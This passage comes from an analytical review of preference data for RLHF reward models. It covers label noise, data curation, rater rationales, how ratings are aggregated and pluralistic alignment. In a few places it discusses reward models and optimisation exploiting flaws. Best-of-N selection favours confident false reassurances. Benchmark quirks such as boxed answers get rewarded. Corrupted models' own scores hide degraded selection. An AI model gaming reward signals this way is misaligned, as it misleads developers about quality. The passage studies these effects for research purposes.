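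The formula predicts this pattern, because accuracy depends only on which response is ahead, while the margin depends on how far ahead it is. The formula does not predict Gemma's resilience. A reward model whose gaps matched the recorded odds would lose at least half its margin by the time 25% of labels were wrong. Larger models may tolerate more errors, as Wu suggests, but the estimate for Gemma is based on three training runs at each level of corruption.

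Label errors can also change many individual rankings with little change in accuracy. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these would probably have changed even if Wu had retrained the model on the original labels. The models trained on reversed labels also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

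The original labels were already noisy. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAL* that an open reward model trained on the same Anthropic pairs still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of them. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked as the raters did both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs it had ranked the opposite way both times. Many of the labels that the reward model contradicted are therefore probably mistakes, although the two language models may share a bias.

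Errors in the test labels also make the measured fall in accuracy smaller than the true fall, by the same formula. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels were already wrong. At 15%, a true fall of 6.4 points would be measured as 4.5 points. That difference is too small to explain why accuracy fell so little.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or the closest pairs. Most of the signal remained after errors on the large-margin pairs, but it nearly disappeared in both models after errors on the closest pairs. Errors on the closest pairs led DeBERTa to rank 40% of the test pairs differently from the uncorrupted version, compared with 23% for errors on the large-margin pairs.

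Raters are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, but this result may overstate the harm those mistakes do. Wu reversed every label in the selected set, whereas a rater who can't tell two responses apart would guess and reverse only about half. Guessing on 30% of pairs would make 15% of labels wrong and teach the model nothing consistent. Reversing all of them teaches it the opposite of whatever small differences had decided the choices. An experiment with guessed labels would better show the effect of confused raters.

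### Letting corrupted reward models choose

Wu ran a best-of-N test to see whether a weaker signal leads to worse responses. In this test, a reward model selects the response it scores highest from N responses to the same prompt. A small language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The corrupted reward models chose from sets of up to 64 responses, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the responses they chose.

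Using a model trained on the original labels to choose a response raised the score by 0.335 over choosing at random. The gain shrank as more labels were corrupted and disappeared at 50% corruption. The scores given by the models trained on corrupted labels still kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

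A clean reward model is a convenient standard, but a weak one because it learned from the same Anthropic raters and has whatever biases they shared. If it favors long, reassuring answers, a corrupted model that picks a short, correct one scores lower. The test therefore measures how far the corrupted models drifted from the clean one, and people might have judged some of the choices differently. Wu also acknowledges that choosing among finished responses is simpler than full RLHF, where the language model keeps adapting to the reward.

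### More data or cleaner data

Skywork, by contrast, repaired existing labels. Liu and colleagues gathered preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of them labelled by AI. Starting from a small seed dataset, they added pairs over eight rounds. In each round, people checked some labels, and language models checked others using the human-checked pairs as examples. The table shows the average benchmark score of reward models trained on the accumulated data.

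| Data accumulated | Unchecked labels | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed pairs kept with labels reversed | Checked by AI alone, disputed pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| After four rounds | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 |
| After eight rounds | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 |

Removing disputed pairs improved the model, even though it left less training data. Putting them back with their labels reversed added another four points, which is good evidence that many of those labels had been wrong. AI checking achieved much less without human guidance. When the team then added a further 12 million unchecked pairs, the resulting reward model did not beat the one trained on the seed data.

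The 12 million extra pairs with unchecked labels didn't help, which suggests that the label errors followed a pattern rather than being random, that the pairs repeated what the model already knew, or both. Combining all the public datasets that the team tested gave a score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single dataset.

Careful checking was also affordable. Liu and colleagues employed fewer than 20 raters over about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 pairs from the checked collection, outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

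NVIDIA found that adding more human ratings can also fail to improve a reward model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 pairs from more than 6,400 raters, who could search the web but not use AI tools. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and programming raters needed work experience. A reward model trained only on the English data scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones. Adding 8,000 multilingual pairs lowered the score to 68.9%.

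On a different benchmark, RM-Bench, the multilingual pairs alone produced a better reward model than the whole dataset did, so they weren't simply bad. But their raters came from a different vendor and gave more hedged judgements. Length also affected the English reward model's scores much more. Mixing data from groups with different rating habits may have hurt more than the extra pairs helped.

Training methods meant to counter bad labels have a mixed record. Wu cites a 2024 study in which reward models withstood random reversals of up to 30% or 40% of the labels. Wu also cites several methods that correct for errors during training, but these assume that the developer can identify the pattern of errors, which is hard when raters share a misconception. Liu and colleagues compared variants of one of their older reward models and found that every version with a modified training formula had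 a lower average score than the original, though they caution that this may not hold for other models.

Skywork also checked whether its new reward models produced better language models. It trained two small open models by reinforcement learning and averaged their scores on four tests of chatbot responses.

| Reward model used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned on example answers only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
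| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| New Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Reinforcement learning with the earlier reward model left Llama slightly worse than no reinforcement learning, while the new reward model improved both language models. This is the best evidence here that work on preference data improves the final language model. The improvement can't be credited to label accuracy alone, because the new reward model was also trained on far more data.

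### Training on the reasons themselves

A preference label records that response A beat response B, but not why. A may have won because it was accurate or only because it was longer, and a model has to infer which from many examples. Adding the reason to the training data could give the model this information directly.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, tried this with machine-written rationales. They left the labels alone, told a small language model which response had won, and asked it to explain why. They then trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. They also trained the model to predict the words of the rationale.

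On one dataset, a model trained on about 3,000 pairs with rationales beat the starting model about 60% of the time, while ordinary DPO needed 9,000 pairs to do the same. The responses were also less than a fifth as long, but accuracy on a trivia test rose by only 0.8 points. GPT-4o judged which responses won, and none of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters.

The content of the rationales mattered. A model trained on shuffled rationales, each explaining some other pair, won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the correct ones. A model trained on rationales rewritten to mean the opposite won 10%. The very low win rate with shuffled rationales suggests that irrelevant text damaged the model's ability to answer, so it is weak evidence of how much a good rationale adds.

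None of this made the labels more accurate. If a rater had picked the false answer about honey, the language model would have generated an explanation for that choice too, perhaps one that praised the answer's reassuring tone. Training on that explanation could then have reinforced the mistake.

Reasons written by human raters gave a less encouraging result. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, another NVIDIA project, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five raters judge each pair of responses and write a justification. They kept the three most similar choices for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, which raised agreement between raters (weighted kappa) from 0.49 to 0.84. They then used different parts of the justifications to train a model to compare two responses in words and name the better one.

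| What the model learned to produce | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Up to three full justifications per pair, each with its verdict | 88.1% |
| One full justification per pair, with its verdict | 86.1% |
| A sentence naming the better response, without reasons | 88.4% |
| Only "1" or "2" | 90.0% |

On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners, training on raters' choices alone worked best overall. Training on their full justifications did slightly better on difficult chat questions (82.2% against 80.0%) but much worse on mathematics and programming (84.9% against 90.9%). Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and let raters write freely, so more structured reasons or a larger dataset might change the result.

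Raters' strength of preference, which takes one click to record, proved more useful. When the same team weighted each pair by how strongly raters had preferred one response, a conventional reward model's score rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. The best version, which also learned from separate helpfulness ratings, reached 94.1%.

### Did writing reasons improve the choices?

The justification experiment cannot show whether writing reasons makes raters more careful, because every rater in it had to write them. Even the model trained to output only "1" or "2" learned from choices that raters had to justify, so it would have benefited from any extra care as much as the others. The lower scores for full justifications are therefore evidence against training on that text, but not against asking raters to write it.

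A developer would need three sets of labels for the same pairs to separate the effect of writing reasons on raters' choices from the effect of training on those reasons. One group of raters would only choose, and a second would choose and justify. The developer would train one model on the first group's choices, another on the second group's choices, and a third on the second group's choices and reasons. Comparing the first two models would show whether having to write improved the choices, and comparing the last two would show whether the text itself helped.

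Written comments may be more useful for repairing a response than for scoring it. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a companion dataset by asking raters to write 50 to 250 words on how helpful a response was, then asking other people to edit the response based on those comments. They trained one model to write such feedback and another to make the edits. An editor can use a comment such as "pasteurising does not kill the spores" to find the sentence that needs fixing, whereas a reward model could only lower the score of the whole response.

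With these two models revising its drafts, an NVIDIA chatbot scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which an AI judge compares responses. It had scored 85.0 in NVIDIA's earlier tests. Part of the improvement came from extra computing when answering, because the system wrote many drafts, comments and revisions for each prompt.

### Why a better benchmark score may not mean a better model

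Most of these experiments used a reward model's benchmark score to judge labels, but that score can be a poor predictor of how well a language model trained with the reward model will perform. Wang and colleagues used three reward models to train the same starting model, which had scored 62.4 on Arena Hard.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
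| Multilingual data | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| English data | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The reward model that did best on RM-Bench produced the weakest language model. This may be partly because each language model was trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the multilingual one was trained on different prompts. RM-Bench also tests whether a reward model can ignore length and formatting, whereas an AI judge on Arena Hard may favor long, well-formatted answers.

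A more general reason is that a benchmark uses pairs someone has already chosen, while training searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a flaw, such as a confident false reassurance, that the reward model scores above everything else, and that it ranks all other drafts correctly. Only about 2% of random pairs include a flawed draft, so the reward model's accuracy is about 98%. But the highest-scoring of 64 drafts will be flawed 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). Reinforcement learning can raise that rate by making the flaw more common in later drafts.

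Benchmarks also have quirks that a reward model can exploit. In some of RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution puts its answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under a heading, so a model could score well by favoring boxed answers. Other benchmarks penalize reward models whose raters were given different criteria. NVIDIA asked its programming raters to value readable comments and good style as well as correct code. A reward model trained only on their choices did poorly on programming tests where the preferred response depends only on correctness.

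The training method can matter more than label errors or written reasons. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used their 94.1% reward model to train a language model with two reinforcement learning algorithms. The language model's Arena Hard score rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with PPO and to 85.0 with REINFORCE. A developer comparing two rating processes therefore has to keep the algorithm and its settings the same, or tune them equally well for both. The developer also needs to check that the model judging the responses is capable enough. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, which they warn may be too weak to assess models that rival or surpass it.

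## What a rating is taken to represent, and how to combine ratings

A developer needs to decide what labels should represent before judging whether a new rating process has produced better ones. This is easy for the honey question, because a good label matches the medical facts. But raters disagree about the woman on antidepressants. Some think a chatbot should explain how doctors lower a dose, and others think it should only refer her to a doctor. The developer then has to decide whose judgement the label should record, and how to combine several judgements into one score.

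### Three roles for a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- Under the extension model, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. A good rater predicts what the designers would say, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree.
- Under the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive.
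- Under the authority model, raters represent the public and have some right to decide. Their votes count because of who they are, even if the designers think they are wrong. One rater has no such authority. It takes a random or representative group, and a developer who agrees to be bound by it.

Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, because OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. Anthropic's early programme fits the evidence model, since it relied on its raters' own understanding of "helpful" and "harmful". Jury learning, a 2022 method, is an example of authority. It predicts how each rater would label an item and lets the developer choose which groups sit on the "jury".

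Mixing the roles can defeat their purpose. If a developer recruits a representative panel and then removes everyone who disagrees with its researchers, the remaining raters are no longer representative. If it also tells the public that the panel made the decisions, it shifts responsibility onto people who had no power to make them. Coyne considers evidence and authority the easiest pair to combine. People accept a jury's verdict, for example, partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the jurors were chosen at random.

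### What each role implies for the rating process

Coyne applies the models to how developers select, instruct and check raters. They also give different answers about sources, justifications and discussion.

| | Extending the designers' judgement | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult sources? | Yes, chiefly the developer's guidelines | Yes | Only to understand the response | Yes, with balanced information |
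| Justify choices? | Yes, by naming the rule applied | Yes, so that others can check the evidence | Only to reveal misunderstandings | Useful to the public, but a vote counts without it |
| Discuss cases? | Yes, with the designers | Yes, after judging alone | Not before recording a view | Yes, if designers don't steer it and dissent stands |
| Remove raters for disagreeing? | Yes, with the designers | Only if checked facts show they are often wrong | No | No |

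Whether raters should discuss their answers depends on what the ratings are taken to represent. Three raters who talk until they agree may produce a better label for a medical fact, but they would ruin a survey of what people think. Whatever the ratings represent, a developer can remove raters who click at random, because random clicks don't express anyone's judgement.

### Splitting a contested response into separate questions

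Coyne recommends dividing the judgement into dimensions and judging each in the way that suits it. Expert raters would check factual accuracy, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, and the designers would settle style by their own taste. A representative panel would decide whether the chatbot should take a stance on political controversies.

The explanation for the woman on antidepressants is a good test because its facts are sound but people disagree about whether a chatbot should give them. Pharmacists with access to sources would check what it says about withdrawal and gradual dose reduction. Staff would choose the tone. A public panel would decide whether a chatbot should give such explanations or only refer people to a doctor. This improves on one overall rating because a pharmacist who dislikes medical chatbots can't mark a true statement as false, and the panel can't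 overrule the pharmacists on the facts.

But the questions can't be fully separated. The panel needs to know how many readers would try to lower the dose on their own, a factual question that perhaps nobody has studied. Someone has to brief the panel, and the briefing may sway the vote. Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election. He assigns it to the authority model while granting that there is a fact about who won. A panel with the power to decide this could also vote for silence on other politically awkward facts, so the developer would need to limit in advance what the panel can decide.

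The separate ratings must also be combined into one reward. Coyne acknowledges this and replies that his framework applies to the weights used to combine them too. Designers, experts or a representative panel could set the weights, but the designers would still choose which of these groups does so.

### Guidelines that impose a standard or invite opinions

The wording of instructions can favour one role before a rater sees any responses. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call guidelines prescriptive if they tell raters to apply one stated standard and descriptive if they invite personal views. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

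| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Changing the question and adding a short definition made little difference, so the detailed guidelines probably produced the rise. The paradox of rare labels doesn't explain it either, because the published figures imply that each group gave the less common label to between 17% and 21% of posts.

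The third group had a rulebook and agreed about what it covered, but they didn't necessarily hold more similar opinions about hate. The experiment measured agreement, so it doesn't show how often they applied the rules correctly.

Röttger and colleagues consider both kinds of guideline legitimate and object to datasets that follow neither. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) extend the distinction to chatbot data and find the two approaches mixed there too. For example, OpenAI's 2019 paper calls the evaluation of summaries subjective and on the same page discusses disagreement as "noise" that one might hope to average out.

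Prescriptive guidelines can set a standard other than the developer's own. A representative panel could write the rules, and trained raters could extend the panel's judgement by applying them. Coyne describes a version of this called Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body chosen to be representative picks the principles and a language model applies them.

### What pooled ratings hide

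Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A and choose it with probability 0.9, while the other 40% prefer B and choose it with probability 0.9. The pooled share for A is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

A population in which everyone is nearly indifferent, and picks A 58% of the time, gives the same result.

| | Divided population | Nearly indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for A | 58% | 58% |
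| Two different raters agree | 51% | 51% |
| The same rater repeats her choice | 82% | 51% |
| Reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The reward model therefore learns that A is slightly better, although A is much better for most people and much worse for the rest. Separate models for the two groups would score A 2.2 points higher than B for the first group and 2.2 points lower for the second. Repeated pairs reveal this division, provided the developer records who made each choice, but agreement between raters does not.

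Pooled choices also don't show how much people gain or lose. Suppose half the users gain 3 points of benefit from response B compared with A, and half lose 1 point. B is then better by 1 point on average. If half gain 1 point and half lose 3, B is worse by 1 point on average. Raters split evenly in both cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses these numbers to prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which response has the higher average benefit.

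### How a reward model ranks contested responses

When there are more than two responses, pooling ratings can put one first even though most raters prefer another. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or her reading of the instructions. They prove that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by the average probability that raters prefer it to another candidate.

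Suppose 60% of raters rank the three antidepressant responses as referral, explanation, instructions. The other 40% dislike evasive answers and rank them as explanation, instructions, referral.

| | Against referral | Against explanation | Against instructions | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Referral | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Instructions | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

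The explanation gets the highest reward even though 60% of raters put the referral first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of the same pattern with five people and three colours, where red wins although three of the five prefer blue.

This happens because training stops changing a response's reward when the model's predicted wins for that response, added up over all its comparisons, equal the wins that raters gave it. The explanation's wide margin over the instructions therefore makes up for its loss to the referral. The fitted model scores the explanation 0.31 points above the referral and predicts that 57.6% of raters would choose it over the referral, when only 40% do.

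That may be a good outcome, since the explanation is everyone's first or second choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that Borda favours this kind of compromise over a response with narrower majority support. Critics say Borda also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

A drawback is that the winner depends on which other responses the developer includes, even when the raters' opinions stay the same. If the developer leaves out the instructions, the referral wins 60 to 40. A referral also wins if the language model produces four nearly identical referrals, which score 54% each against 52% for the explanation.

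Borda also rewards lying. If the 60% who favour the referral falsely claim to prefer the instructions to the explanation, the referral wins with 60%. The instructions move up to second place with 50% and the explanation falls to 40%, even though everyone considers the explanation better than the instructions.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), a reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of their features can't follow the Borda rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that such a model can even rank a response below one that every rater considers worse.

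*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. But one label doesn't show whether people disagree. In the example, there is a 40% chance that the one rater would choose the explanation over the referral, and the data would then not show that most people disagreed with her.

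### Other ways to combine ratings

*Differential Voting* (2026) shows that changing the training formula can make a reward model follow voting rules other than Borda. The main alternatives would treat the three responses differently.

| Method | Result for the three responses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pooling | Explanation first | Depends on which responses are compared |
| Majority vote on each pair | Referral first | Treats 60 to 40 like 100 to 0 |
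| Predicted distribution of scores | A record of how divisive each response is | Needs a further rule to choose one |
| Separate models for groups | Referral for one group, explanation for the other | Someone must decide which model a user gets |
| Extra weight for a minority | Explanation, if the 40% strongly object to the referral | A small group may block what most people want |

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win. Majority voting suits factual questions when raters make independent mistakes. On questions of values, it discards the minority's preferences, even if 40% of raters hold them, and no later method can recover them from the combined label.

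*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) tested how different ways of combining ratings affect trained models. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. On the study's scale, majority voting lowered toxicity by 0.158, picking one rating at random by 0.146, and using only unanimous items by 0.039. The authors conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But majority voting barely beat a random rating, and keeping every rating probably also meant more training examples, which might explain part of the gain. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the model represents minority views better, and a standard reward model trained on all the ratings still pools them.

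Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The model can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one using a single pair of responses, because both populations can produce the same win rate, such as 58%. It can distinguish them using comparisons with other responses. A divisive response may win about 60% of the time against either a decent response or a poor one, while a mediocre response nearly always beats a poor one.

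They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward model's training data didn't indicate which criterion applied to which pair. In one version, the responses accounted for 89% of the predicted variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness data, but 53% when it trained on both. This drop showed that the method could detect the mix of two standards.

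The team then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both criteria preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of them. The best distributional model did so for 13.4% when the researchers judged each response by the very bottom of its range of scores, but for 32.1% when they used the average, which was worse than the standard model. The benefit therefore came from caution towards disputed responses. That caution is appropriate when a response gives instructions for a crime, but it lets the harshest judges block any response, and they might also block a useful explanation about medication. The test used ready-made answers, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with this method would behave.

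Using a separate model for each group avoids averaging the groups together. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a main language model consults smaller models that each represent a community. With the two main models tested, its answers covered 27.8% and 50.3% more of the relevant values than the best alternative. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that the method assumes each small model represents its community well, which is hard to test. The woman on antidepressants may also disagree with most people of her age or background, so asking her how much detail she wants would be more reliable than guessing from her group.

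*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that one winning answer can't express a lack of consensus, and proposes aligning the model in proportion to the population's preferences. A chatbot that applied this literally to the 60 to 40 split would give some users the referral and others the explanation. This represents the raters fairly, but the woman's answer would depend on chance rather than her needs.

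The strongest reason to give a minority extra weight is that it may have much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most find information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, slightly annoying, so training removes it. The few who depend on the grants lose far more than the others gain. Majority voting would wrongly remove the information too. Asking raters how much a choice matters to them would help, though they could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

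### When several answers are acceptable

All these methods assume that raters should choose between responses. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each response was acceptable, and let them accept as many as they liked. For each of 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, three of the participants judged three responses. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two participants. The researchers argue that picking one winner discards valid answers that reflect different cultural perspectives.

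When Malaysia became independent is a good example of a question with valid alternative answers. One person may say 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A single answer could mention both dates, so neither view has to be rejected.

The 79% is much weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a given response would have received at least two of three votes 72% of the time. At least two of the three responses to a prompt would then have done so on about 80% of prompts. Generous raters could therefore produce a result like this with or without cultural differences. The participants' written reasons suggest that at least some of the approvals were thoughtful. Including a few clearly bad responses would have shown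 how readily participants rejected them.

The study also doesn't show that people disagreed. In 70% of cases, a single participant accepted more than one response, and someone can accept two answers while still preferring one. A reward model also doesn't discard the runner-up, since it scores every response. Reinforcement learning could still make the runner-up rare by amplifying a small difference in scores, but Chua and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

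Their question is still worth adding to a rating form, because it shows whether a rater was choosing between two good answers or two bad ones and takes only two more clicks.

### One standard or many

A single standard lets a developer treat disagreement as a sign that a rater has misread the rules or that the rules are unclear, and correct whichever is at fault. Outsiders can read the rules and object to them, but they can't inspect the mix of opinions in a pool of raters. Coyne adds that a single standard keeps responsibility with the developer. It also gives users predictable treatment, which matters when the question is whether to warn someone about withdrawal.

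Preserving disagreement is hard because a few raters per item can't represent a population. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected ratings from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts. Every method that keeps minority opinions also keeps careless ratings, unless the developer has another way to detect the careless ones.

On the other hand, the people who write a single standard may not know whom it harms. The designers of the college chatbot might never think of Pell Grants if nobody on the team had needed one. Ratings from people who had needed one would reveal the problem, and the designers could then add a rule about it. A developer can therefore collect personal views first and write a common standard afterwards. It can't start with the standard and recover personal views later, because raters who were told to apply company policy didn't record their own.
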